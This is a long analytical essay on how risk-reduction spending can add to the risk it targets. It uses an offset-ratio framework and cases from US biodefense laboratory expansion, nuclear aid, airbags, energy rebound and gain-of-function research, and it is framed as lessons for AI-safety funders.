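# When money spent to reduce a danger increases it: precedents from biodefense, nuclear aid and other fields, and what they tell AI-safety funders

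## How a risk-reduction program can add to the risk

Risk-reduction funding is money whose stated purpose is to make a particular harm, such as an epidemic, a nuclear war or a flood, less likely or less damaging. Some of this money also adds to the danger it targets, and the two best-known cases are American. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to addresses in the United States; 22 people fell ill and 5 died. The federal government responded by paying for new laboratories to study dangerous germs, which can escape or be stolen from any of these laboratories. In the 1950s, the United States began exporting reactors, training and nuclear material for civilian use under a program called Atoms for Peace, and a few of the recipients used the help for military purposes.

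It is harder to tell whether either program made the world more dangerous on balance than whether it added some danger. AI-safety funders have reason to ask the harder question about their own grants.

### Hazard, exposure, dual use, counterfactual

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a stock of pathogens, a government's option to build a bomb, or a river in flood. Exposure is the people and property the hazard can reach. Disaster planners use both words in roughly this way. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide from the United Nations disaster-risk office, risk results when a hazard meets people and places that are both exposed and vulnerable. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to damage. The guide defines disaster risk over a given period, which matters because a 1% chance per year is a much greater danger than a 1% chance per century.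 UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the same office, suggests quantifying risk by combining the number of people or types of asset in an area with their vulnerability.

A technology is dual use when it can serve both a protective or civilian purpose and a harmful one. Reactors are the standard example. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, described peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Congress opened up nuclear export policy only eight years later, and the Arms Control Association's history of that policy, *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, quotes the report's line. High-containment laboratories (biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest for work with pathogens) are also dual use. They often hold germs and equipment with both military and civilian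 uses, according to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program, which is easy to confuse with what was happening before it. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, gives an example in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), whose title uses the medical word for harm caused by treatment. Workers who strip asbestos out of buildings sometimes get hurt, and critics of asbestos removal count those injuries against it, but the workers would otherwise have held other jobs that also cause injuries. Only the difference in injuries should count against the removal.

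### Counting the harm

Expected yearly harm is a product of three terms:

**H = N × p × L**

N is the number of places or actors able to cause the event, p is the chance per year that each one causes it, and L is the average loss per event. Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a release, and a release kills 50 people on average. Then the expected harm, H, is 20 × 0.001 × 50, or one death per year. This is a long-run average, and in about 98 years out of 100 there is no release.

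The formula ignores differences between laboratories. Experts told GAO in 2007, for example, that the dangers would be greater in new laboratories with less experience. Where the differences matter, one can calculate p × L for each laboratory and add up the results. L also depends on how many people the event can reach and how vulnerable they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, a 2009 briefing for Congress, broke the problem down in much the same way, into the rate of releases, the rate of illness after a release, and the number of laboratories.

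A program usually lowers H in one place and raises it in another. Wiener calls the danger that the program aims at the target risk, and the danger that the remedy brings with it the countervailing risk. The offset ratio compares the two:

**B = expected harm the program adds ÷ expected harm the program removes**

R is the harm a program removes, and B is the harm it adds divided by R. Both harms are measured against what would have happened without the program. The net gain is R × (1 − B). If B is between 0 and 1, the program adds some danger but still lowers the total, which is a partial offset. If B is above 1, the program has backfired because it adds more harm than it removes.

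In an invented example, five groups are able to attack with a certain germ. Each has a 2% chance per year of doing so, and an attack would kill 1,000 people, so H = 5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 100 expected deaths per year. The government builds 30 laboratories, which develop a vaccine that cuts the deaths per attack to 400. This lowers expected deaths from attacks by 60, to 40 per year. But each laboratory has a 0.1% chance per year of accidentally releasing the germ, which would also kill 400 people. That adds 30 × 0.001 × 400 = 12 expected deaths per year. B is therefore 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2, a partial offset, and total expected deaths fall from 100 to 52 per year.

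If the same 30 laboratories are careless, so that each has a 0.6% chance of a release per year, they add 72 deaths per year. With the same vaccine, B is then 1.2 and the total rises to 112, so the program backfires.

Few real programs have figures this clear, but car airbags come close. Wiener reports federal highway-safety counts from 1997, by which driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19 drivers, and passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. That makes B about 0.01 on the driver's side and about 0.2 on the passenger's, so in both cases the added harm offset only part of the benefit. Because B adds everyone together, an airbag that saves adults and kills children can have a low B overall and a very high one for children. B also depends on the design. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, describes how to reduce the added harm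 without giving up the protection, by putting children in the back seat and building airbags that adjust to the person in front of them.

(B also hides size. A program with B = 3 that removes almost nothing does almost no damage, while B = 0.5 on a program that removes 10,000 deaths means 5,000 added ones. The ratio needs R beside it.)

Energy economists have studied a close relative of B for decades. When a car or boiler becomes more efficient, it becomes cheaper to use, so people use it more and some of the expected energy saving is lost. Economists call this the rebound effect. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies and reports, expresses it as a share of the expected saving, so a 20% rebound means only 80% of the saving is achieved. A 100% rebound cancels the whole saving, according to a companion note from the UK Energy Research Centre. Above 100%,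 total energy use rises, and economists, too, call this "backfire".

Sorrell estimated that the direct rebound from more efficient home heating, cooling and driving in rich countries is probably under 30%. Effects across the whole economy are larger and much less certain. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* that they may cancel more than half of the expected savings. Yet Sorrell found no sign that efficiency gains routinely raise total energy use, an outcome known as backfire. He thought backfire more plausible for technologies that spread through the entire economy, like steam engines and electric motors, than for narrow ones like insulation. So in energy efficiency, the most thoroughly measured of these fields, large partial offsets are common and backfire needs special conditions. It is doubtful how far this applies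 to preventing attacks, because averted attacks leave no record comparable to meter readings.

### Waste, offset, backfire and coincidence

A program can spend a great deal and achieve nothing without adding any danger. The money is wasted because it could have been used elsewhere. Wiener separates waste from added harm with a comparison from hospitals. Triage is a problem of scarcity, because care for one patient is care that another doesn't get. A drug's side effects, however, would occur even if the drug were free and the supply unlimited. This suggests testing any complaint about a program by imagining that the program had cost nothing. If the complaint would no longer apply, as with a laboratory that sits empty, it was about waste. If it would still apply, as with a laboratory that leaks, it is about added harm, or an offset.

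Wasteful spending can also add to the risk, however. The Congressional Research Service warned that agencies with more laboratory space than they needed might feel pressure to request larger research budgets to justify the running costs. The empty laboratories would then fill with pathogen work that nobody had previously thought necessary.

Partial offset and backfire differ only in which side of 1 the ratio falls on. Backfire is a reason to stop the program or change it a great deal, whereas a partial offset by itself is only a reason to look for a better design. Wiener would have regulators maximize the harm removed minus the harm added, also counting the cost of the analysis, rather than follow a rule of "do no harm" or "ignore side effects". By that standard, the careful laboratories in the invented example, which avoid a net 48 deaths per year, are better than a program that adds no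 danger but avoids only 20.

Coincidence, in which the hazard grows while the program runs but would have grown anyway, is the hardest of the four to rule out. For example, the expansion of American high-containment laboratories began in the 1990s and accelerated after the anthrax letters, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), so some of the laboratories that opened after 2001 might have opened anyway.

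The correction can be large. In the example of the careless laboratories, B was 1.2. Suppose that universities would have built 15 of the 30 laboratories with their own money, but that nobody would have developed the vaccine without the program. The program is then responsible for 36 added deaths, not 72, and B drops to 0.6. The result changes from backfire to partial offset, although the laboratories are no safer. The correction can also raise B. If a company would have produced the vaccine anyway, the harm removed by the program shrinks towards zero.

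In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which Wiener describes, trained reviewers went through more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State to separate injuries caused by treatment from those caused by illness. They found treatment injuries in 3.7% of hospital stays. They had to allow for how sick each patient was, because the sickest patients are frailer and may also need the riskiest treatments. Evaluators of risk-reduction funding face the same problem, because money tends to go where a danger already seems to be growing, but they don't have 30,000 comparable records. Wiener is almost sure that American risk regulation has helped more than it has hurt, but he concedes that this is hard to test because nobody can observe the country with a different regulatory history.

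### Six mechanisms

Added harm can come in by at least six routes, and each of them moves a particular term of the formula.

- Added capacity raises N, because every new laboratory is one more place where a release can start.
- Dangerous findings raise L when an experiment produces something worse than nature has, and N when publication lets more people repeat it.
- Shared technology raises N, because a reactor and a trained staff bring one more government within reach of a bomb.
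- Changed behaviour raises p when people who feel safer take more chances, as the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers did once regulators had made cars safer.
- Growing exposure raises L, as when a levee makes floods rarer, people build behind it, and the flood that finally tops it destroys more.
- Badly designed payments raise N when the recipient can earn more by making more of the hazard.

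A program can affect several of these at once, increasing the risk through some and reducing it through others. Atoms for Peace raised N, but the Arms Control Association also credits it with the first safeguards (the accounting, inspections and promises meant to keep civilian material out of weapons), which work to lower p.

Even hospitals can have a financial incentive to cause harm. The average harmful drug reaction adds about $2,000 to a patient's bill, and a hospital that charges by the service collects that money. In 1998, Wiener knew of no study that had checked whether such hospitals injure more patients.

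Much of this harm goes uncounted because an agency has a mission and a budget for one target risk, while the side effects fall in another agency's territory or on people with no voice in the decision. Wiener lists all of these reasons, along with narrow thinking. The laboratories fit this pattern. When GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies for its 2007 testimony, it found none responsible for working out the combined risk of the expansion, which is the top half of B.

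### Why a rise in N does not prove backfire

The number of high-containment laboratories on the federal register for the most dangerous pathogens rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010. GAO argued in 2013 that the expansion necessarily raised the national risk, because every laboratory has some chance of an accident and each new one adds to the total, even if modern equipment makes it safer than the old ones. The White House science office disputed both that the risk had risen and that the number of laboratories had grown. GAO answered that its claim rested on "probability theory" and assumed nothing about the size of the increase.

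GAO is right that more laboratories mean more risk if everything else stays the same, but "necessarily" is too strong. Money for new buildings may also pay for better practice in old ones, or move germs from bad laboratories to good ones. If N triples while the average p falls to a quarter of its earlier value, N × p falls. But if new laboratories are riskier, as GAO's experts expected, p rises along with N and the risk grows faster than the number of laboratories. The Congressional Research Service thought the size of the change was difficult to measure because release rates, illness rates and even the total number of laboratories were generally unavailable.

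Even a proven rise in laboratory accidents would establish only the numerator of B. Showing either that the program backfired or that it was worth it also requires estimates of the harm it removed, meaning the attacks and epidemics it prevented or made less deadly, and of how many laboratories would exist without it. A program can also add harm without raising N. A levee, for example, doesn't change the number of rivers but adds harm through L.

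## More laboratories and more people with access to pathogens

The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 went to two US senators and to members of the news media. Congress responded by tightening the rules for handling dangerous germs and funding research on them. In the formula, the rules should have lowered p, the yearly chance of a release or theft at each laboratory, while the funding raised N, the number of laboratories.

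The rules built on a 1996 law that required the health department to list "select agents", meaning pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten the public, and to control their movement between laboratories. Under that law, a laboratory that kept select agents but never sent or received any did not have to register. Since 2002, the Bioterrorism Act has required anyone who possesses a select agent to register and everyone with access to it to have an FBI background check. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) keeps the register for human diseases, and a service of the Department of Agriculture keeps it for animal and plant diseases.

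### From emergency money to buildings

After the letters, spending on new biodefense research came to about $1 billion a year, according to GAO's 2009 report on the laboratories. Much of this research needed live pathogens, so the agencies funding it also wanted more laboratories. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main federal funder of infection research, paid for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities and two BSL-4 laboratories, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas. The departments of Defense and Homeland Security planned their own. State health departments used preparedness money to build or enlarge laboratories that could identify pathogens in an emergency.

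Each agency estimated its own needs, and Congress paid for the buildings over several budget years. GAO thought this understandable in an emergency, but more than seven years after the letters, it still could not find a government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed. In Britain, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify a national regulator, and it needed the regulator's consent or a licence before starting certain work. American law imposed duties on laboratories that held select agents but had no equivalent for high-containment laboratories in general.

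The best evidence that the money caused the growth comes from the state laboratories. State public health systems had 69 BSL-3 laboratories in 2001, 71 in 2002 and 139 in 2003. The near-doubling in one year came just after the preparedness money arrived and is hard to explain without it. In 1998, only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had such a laboratory. By March 2009, all 50 states did.

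The evidence is weaker for BSL-4 laboratories, which handle germs such as Ebola. For decades only the Army's institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the CDC in Atlanta had them. Three more opened between 1990 and 2000, so some growth was already under way before the anthrax mailings. Only two more had opened by June 2009, but seven others were being planned, built or tested that year, including a replacement for the old Fort Detrick laboratory. That is far more than the pace of the 1990s would have produced.

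### What the register counted

GAO's main figures come from the CDC's half of the register:

| CDC register | 2004 | 2008 | 2008 as a multiple of 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | 3.3 |
| Institutions with BSL-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | 1.6 |
| People approved for access | 8,335 | 10,365 | 1.2 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 | 1.1 |
| Yearly budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million | 0.85 |

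People usually quote the first row, but it is the least reliable. Institutions did not have to be fully registered until November 12, 2003, so the 2004 count was taken in the system's first year. The number of laboratories then rose from 415 to 782 in a single year. Few institutions can build that fast, so some of the increase is probably due to late paperwork.

Laboratory counts are also hard to compare because an institution could count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. Universities reported 438 laboratories in 2006, 388 in 2007 and 474 in 2008, and it seems unlikely that they closed 50 and then opened 86. The average number of laboratories per institution on the CDC register rose from about three to nearly six, which could reflect new construction, finer counting, or both.

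Late paperwork can't explain all of the growth in the CDC's count, though. The Department of Agriculture's half of the register started under the same law, but its count of BSL-3 laboratories fell slightly, from 290 in 2004 to 281 in 2008. If the CDC's count had grown only because institutions were learning to fill in the forms, the department's count should have grown too.

GAO's counts of BSL-4 laboratories also differ. Its 2007 testimony gave 15, including planned ones, while its 2009 report gave 7 in operation, rising to 13. Counting is difficult partly because one building can hold several laboratories. The CDC had two BSL-4 facilities, one containing two laboratories and the other four. GAO's experts thought floor area would be a better measure than the number of laboratories, but that figure was often unavailable.

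(All of this leaves out BSL-3 laboratories that hold no select agents, whose number the CDC admitted it did not know, and laboratories that American threat-reduction money built abroad.)

### How much safer each laboratory had to become

The number of laboratories rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, so the accident rate per laboratory would have had to fall by about 70% to keep the expected number of accidents the same.

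The required cut depends heavily on what N counts. It is 43% if the count starts in 2005, to skip the first year of registration. If accidents depend on the number of institutions, because safety is mostly a matter of management, it is 38%. If they depend on the number of people with access, it is only 20%. The last figure may be the most accurate for accidents caused by human error, since those require someone to be in the lab. But the count of people is also imperfect, because it includes maintenance, security and computer staff, as well as people who work only at BSL-2.

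It is not known whether p fell by any of these amounts. Better air filters in new buildings should have lowered it, as should the security plans, training and inspections introduced by the 2002 law. But the CDC program went from one inspector for every 17 BSL-3 laboratories in 2004 to one for every 49 in 2008. The number of institutions per inspector rose less, from 6 to about 9. The program also moved some inspection work from contractors to federal staff, which may or may not have improved it. GAO found no evaluation of how the heavier load and smaller budget had affected the quality of oversight, and no national standard for training people moving into the new laboratories.

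### GAO and the White House science office

As the previous section described, GAO and the White House science office disagreed in 2013 over whether the number of laboratories had grown and whether the growth had raised the national risk. If each of n laboratories independently has a chance p of an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident somewhere is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With an invented p of 0.1%, the result is 34% for 415 laboratories and 74% for 1,362. If p falls by 70% as the number of laboratories grows from 415 to 1,362, the result stays at 34%.

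The evidence favours GAO on the first dispute. The number of registered laboratories rose by another 133 between 2008 and 2010. An existing laboratory can join the register without any construction, but the new state and university laboratories were actually built. A census of every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory, with its floor area and opening date, would settle the dispute.

The second dispute is harder to settle because it depends on how the accident rate changed. Someone would need to compare the number of accidents per hour of work with live pathogens before and after the expansion, giving more weight to accidents that could spread disease. They would also need to estimate how many accidents went unreported in each period, because better reporting raises the count even if the danger hasn't grown. If the rate fell by a larger factor than the hours grew, the White House was right.

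No agency could collect this. In 2009 GAO had asked for a single body to assess the country's needs and the combined risk, but the National Security Staff replied that this was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". In 2013 the science office agreed to GAO's milder request for periodic reviews of biodefense research needs, including whether the right laboratories existed to meet them.

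### The insider

The letters themselves probably came from a laboratory. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that the sole culprit was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine and was in charge of producing spores for research. He died of a drug overdose eight days before the FBI made its allegation, so the case never went to trial.

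According to GAO's summary, the FBI's evidence was partly genetic and partly circumstantial. Ivins was in charge of a flask of spores with the same mutations as those in the letters. He had worked late at night around the time of both mailings and could not adequately explain why. Investigators believed that he had given them false samples. He was also under pressure over a vaccine whose manufacturer had lost its approval, and he thought it essential to the institute's anthrax program. The FBI closed the case in 2010 without changing its conclusion.

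A committee of the National Academies reviewed the science in 2011 and found it weaker than the government had claimed. The genetic results were consistent with spores from Ivins's flask but did not prove the link, and the committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, a type of anthrax that laboratories use in research. The doubt is mainly about which laboratory and which person were involved. It is much more likely than not that somebody with access to a research stock was involved.

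This matters for the offset ratio because Fort Detrick's anthrax work was itself funded to reduce the risk from anthrax. If the FBI was right, that work supplied the material, equipment and skill for an anthrax attack. In that case the attack counts against the older, smaller biodefense program and not against the expansion, which came afterwards. It is still a warning about the expansion, which increased the number of laboratories and people with access to pathogens.

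Tracking inventory is a poor defence against an insider, because bacteria reproduce, so a thief needs only a trace, and nobody can count the contents of a flask exactly. Experts told GAO that normal counting error could hide the loss of up to 5% of the material. Screening did no better in this case. During the investigation Ivins kept his security clearance and passed a lie-detector test. In 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest civilian award for his work on the vaccine. In November 2007 the Army barred him from its high-containment laboratories, but at about the same time it certified him as reliable under its own personnel program.

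The background check that Congress made compulsory after the letters looks for criminal convictions, illegal immigration status, drug use and similar disqualifications. The two agencies that keep the register, known jointly as the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), reported that the check stopped 18 people in 2024, seven of whom were in the country unlawfully. A long-serving Army scientist with a security clearance would probably have passed. The government's advisory board on biosecurity found too little evidence that stricter personality and reliability screening works to justify the burden on laboratories, and some scientists told GAO that it damages morale.

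GAO pointed out that, if Ivins did it, he was one person in about 60 years, among several thousand with the opportunity. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of approved people, a 24% increase would turn one attack in 60 years into one in 48. But by the usual statistical test, a single attack in 60 years is compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 11 years to one every 2,400, so the uncertainty about the original rate is much larger than the change due to the expansion.

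### Accidents

GAO's experts agreed that laboratory accidents are rare, and that many probably go unreported because most do no serious harm. A case at Texas A&M University shows how an accident can go unreported.

In February 2006, a microbiologist there helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects farm animals, into an airborne mist. She normally worked with tuberculosis and had neither authorisation nor training for *Brucella*. She was infected while cleaning the chamber afterwards, and nobody noticed. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later and saw nothing wrong. She fell ill after more than six weeks, and her doctor, who did not know what she worked with, thought she had flu. She was diagnosed with brucellosis about two months after the exposure, by which time she was seriously ill. The law required the university to report the infection, but it did not.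 A watchdog group found out about a year later from documents it had obtained under Texas's freedom-of-information law.

The more famous accidents happened at older, more experienced laboratories. In June 2014, staff at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria to colleagues in less protected laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. Because some might still have been alive, dozens of employees took antibiotics as a precaution. In 2015, the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for about a decade been shipping live anthrax spores as dead ones to laboratories across the United States and abroad. Nobody fell ill in either case. In both, the sender used a procedure that did not reliably kill the bacteria, and the recipients had taken no precautions against live anthrax. Such an error can expose more people when more laboratories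 receive samples, so expansion can increase the damage from a mistake even at a laboratory that existed long before the expansion.

These cases also count against the idea that new laboratories are more dangerous than established ones. GAO's experts had expected them to be in 2007, but by 2009 GAO's position was that nobody knew how the two compared. New buildings do have their own problems. The power failed at a new CDC laboratory building in Atlanta that included BSL-4 space, though no germ escaped. Investigators found that construction workers next door had cut a buried grounding cable some time before, and that local building codes had not required anyone to watch for this.

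The clearest escape in the cases GAO studied happened in Britain, which had the stricter licensing system. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from pipes at the Pirbright research site and infected cattle on nearby farms. The virus is nearly harmless to people but can ruin farmers. Licensing may still have prevented other accidents.

The best recent figures on laboratory accidents in the United States come from the Federal Select Agent Program, to which laboratories must report every theft, loss or release. In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. Most of the losses were record-keeping errors. A "release" includes any exposure of a worker, such as a needle-stick or a spill outside a safety cabinet, so most releases never leave the building.

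Of the 273 releases, 83 came from registered institutions and 190 from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that didn't know a patient's sample contained a dangerous germ. The unregistered institutions accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release. Most of the people exposed to select agents at work in 2024 were therefore exposed through ordinary medical work, which would have happened even without biodefense laboratories.

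The 83 releases from registered institutions equal about 9 a year for every 1,000 approved people, or one for every three institutions. None made anybody ill. Determining whether the expansion raised or lowered the rate would require the same ratio for the years around 2001, when most of these laboratories did not have to report releases.

According to the program, no laboratory worker has died from work in regulated laboratories since 2003, and no illnesses have been reported among the public. That is a good record, but it excludes workers who fell ill and recovered, like the microbiologist in Texas. It also relies on laboratories to report their own cases, and the Texas report arrived a year late and by accident.

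The record is also too short to rule out rare escapes into the community. When an event has not happened in n years, a rule of thumb puts its highest plausible yearly rate at about 3 ÷ n. After 22 years without a reported public illness, that rate is about 0.14, or one every seven years. The record therefore rules out frequent escapes, but not one every ten or twenty years, which might be far too many for a contagious germ.

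### The register since 2010

The number of institutions on the register mostly fell from 2015 onward, to 230 at the end of 2024. Of these, 181 were approved for BSL-3 work and 8 for BSL-4. In 2008, the two halves of the register together listed 279 institutions with BSL-3 laboratories, so the number with BSL-3 has dropped by about a third. The number of approved people has also fallen, from 10,365 for the CDC alone in 2008 to 8,902 for both agencies at the end of 2024.

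Some of this decline may reflect changes to the list of select agents, which can take an institution off the register without closing any laboratory. The remaining institutions may also have more rooms each than before. Still, much of the rise has disappeared by both of these measures, which counts against the claim that the post-2001 money permanently raised N.

Supervision looks closer than it was in 2008. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, nearly one per institution. It depends on yearly funding, and a 43-day lapse in autumn 2025 limited its work. It still issued 164 final inspection reports for 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 working days, and the lapse caused 19 of the 20 delays (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

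Laboratories that shrink or close leave equipment behind. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released on October 1, 2026, covers how federal agencies dispose of theirs. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*, agencies sold unneeded equipment to apparent resellers between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, although the government restricts its export because it could be used maliciously. The committee's chairman warned that lone attackers or hostile states might have acquired it, though the sales are not evidence that any did. Closing a laboratory may therefore not remove all of the capacity that opening it added.

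### What the laboratories have delivered

The program's benefits are the denominator of the offset ratio, and they are at least as hard to measure as the accidents. The program was supposed to produce vaccines, drugs and tests that would make an attack less deadly or less tempting.

Doctors recently gave the anthrax vaccine Cyfendus and antibiotics to several people exposed during an outbreak in Wyoming cattle, and a study in *NEJM Evidence* examined the vaccine's use, according to its manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions (2026). Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to inhaled anthrax, so the evidence that Cyfendus works after exposure comes entirely from animals. Experiments in which animals inhale anthrax require BSL-3 precautions. A vaccine of this kind would therefore be very hard to develop without some high-containment laboratories.

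It is less clear how many. An older anthrax vaccine existed before 2001, and antibiotics alone protect many people who start them early, so the expansion deserves credit only for improving on these. The company also has an interest in the vaccine's reputation.

Natural epidemics probably offer a stronger case than anthrax does. During the mpox outbreak of 2022, American clinics gave more than a million doses of Jynneos, a vaccine that the US government had paid to develop as a defence against smallpox. But a Danish company makes Jynneos, so its success is better evidence for buying countermeasures than for building American laboratories. The federal Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, where one of the two new BSL-4 laboratories had opened by 2009, tested both the drug remdesivir and the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 in monkeys in 2020. Other laboratories could have done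 these tests, perhaps some weeks later, but getting results a few weeks earlier in a pandemic can save a great many lives. One such case would be enough for the benefit to exceed all the harm that regulated American laboratories are known to have done since 2003.

Laboratories also do routine work that gets little attention. In 2024, they reported 1,484 identifications of select agents in samples from patients, animals and the environment, including 214 of the bacterium that causes tularemia and 12 of the one that causes plague. Registered institutions made about three-quarters of the reports that the CDC handled. The state laboratories built after 2001 exist largely to identify pathogens quickly, so that a doctor can learn within a day that a patient has plague, choose the right antibiotic and warn the patient's family.

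Other parts of the program have so far delivered little, which is waste rather than added harm. In 2009, GAO's list of planned BSL-4 laboratories included the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, which was to work on livestock diseases at an estimated cost of $1.14 billion. According to a Department of Agriculture document listed in Homeland Security News Wire's biosecurity news digest, *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, the facility's high-containment rooms need repairs and upgrades to make them suitable for housing animals. The document also reports $75.8 million in questioned costs.

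On the known record since 2003, the expansion's harms appear to have offset part of its benefits. It has led to more exposures and at least one serious illness, but it has also helped with real diseases. The harms would outweigh the benefits only if something happened that hasn't yet, most plausibly the escape or theft of a germ that spreads from person to person.

That possibility depends much more on L, the loss per event, than on the total number of laboratories. The agents that appear most often on the CDC's side of the register are three species of *Brucella* and a weakened strain of anthrax, none of which spreads easily between people. One careless laboratory with a contagious virus would add more to the danger of an epidemic than a hundred more laboratories working on these agents, and the difference would be greater if it were running experiments to make the virus more dangerous.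 In GAO's figures, each laboratory counts as one, whichever kind it is.

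## Research that creates the danger in order to study it

A new laboratory gives existing germs one more place to escape from without making them deadlier. Some defensive research, however, can create a virus that did not exist before or reveal which wild virus could start a pandemic. Either result can raise L, the loss per event, far more than a few extra laboratories raise N.

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as adapting flu viruses to grow well in vaccine factories. The dispute is about the small share that could produce a virus that both spreads easily among people and kills many of them.

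### From justification to copying

Researchers justify this work on the grounds that an animal virus might one day evolve to spread among people. They propose to find out how close it is, so that health agencies will recognise the warning signs. The experiment either fails, which is mildly reassuring, or produces a virus that can spread among people. At first, only the laboratories that hold the virus can release it. Once the work is published, everyone else learns that such a virus can be made, and often how to make it. Other scientists repeat or extend the work, mostly for good reasons, and each of them becomes another possible source of an accident.

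The expected number of pandemics that the project adds therefore has two parts:

**(n × y × p) + (m × t × q)**

In the first part, n laboratories work for y years, each with a yearly chance p of starting a pandemic. In the second, m people can repeat the work for t years after publication, each with a yearly chance q of starting a pandemic by accident or on purpose. To use invented numbers, if two laboratories work for five years and p is 1 in 10,000, their work adds 0.001 expected pandemics. If 1,000 people can then repeat the work for 30 years and q is only 1 in 10 million, publication adds 0.003, three times as much. The funder can stop the first part by closing the laboratories but can't stop the second, because nobody can recall a published paper.

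If another team would have published the same result five years later, the paper adds five years of danger instead of 30, and the second part falls to 0.0005.

### The 2011 bird-flu studies

In the early 2000s the bird-flu virus H5N1 occasionally infected people and killed more than 60% of those known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Two teams set out to learn which genetic changes would let it spread between mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the purpose was to give public-health surveillance a set of markers to look for. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces the money to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), through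 a centre for influenza research and surveillance at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York.

Both teams succeeded. In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his altered virus passed between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as a stand-in for people. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the board recommended in December that the journals publish the papers without the methods and that only approved researchers see the details. Holding back the results of publicly funded research after submission had no precedent.

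In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The dispute over publication ended sooner. In March 2012 the advisory board reviewed revised versions of the two papers and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The revised text made it clearer that no ferret had died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to share the methods with only some scientists. *Nature* published its paper in full in May, and *Science* did the same in June.

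So the only safeguard at the publication step was an advisory board, which saw the work after the experiments were over and one author had described his at a conference. By then the board could only have slowed the spread of the methods. The time to decide whether to do the experiments was when NIH chose what to fund. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes how the board approved a proposed framework for overseeing dual-use research in 2007, but the government adopted no policy until the bird-flu papers forced it to almost five years later.

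As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the two papers, and neither virus has caused an outbreak. It is harder to tell whether the papers led other labs to do similar work. In 2013 a Chinese team in Harbin published a study of hybrid flu viruses that spread between guinea pigs, but the team may have begun that work before the 2012 papers came out.

The surveillance benefit looks real but small. Health agencies check new H5N1 samples for mutations that help the virus adapt to mammals, and laboratory experiments identified some of those mutations. But this helps only once someone has taken a sample. H5N1 seems to have spread in American dairy cattle for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024. Testing more cows would have shortened that delay, but better knowledge of mutations would not have. Lipsitch and Galvani made a more general version of this objection in *Ethical Alternatives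 to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They applied a rule from the Nuremberg Code, the standard for medical experiments that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. Under that rule, research that endangers lives must have benefits that are large enough to offset the risk and can't be obtained by safer means. They argued that safer work would do more for both surveillance and vaccines.

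Defenders of the experiments argued that the same virus might already have been evolving in nature. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though no strain had all of them. Before 2011, some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals. Settling that doubt had some value, because it could have justified more spending on bird flu vaccines, but knowing that the virus can adapt would have been enough for that, without the recipe.

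### Collecting viruses from wildlife

Virus hunters sample bats, rodents and other animals for unknown viruses, but don't alter the viruses they find. Starting in 2009, USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, spent about $200 million on one such program, PREDICT. It worked in some 30 countries, found more than 900 new viruses and trained thousands of people.

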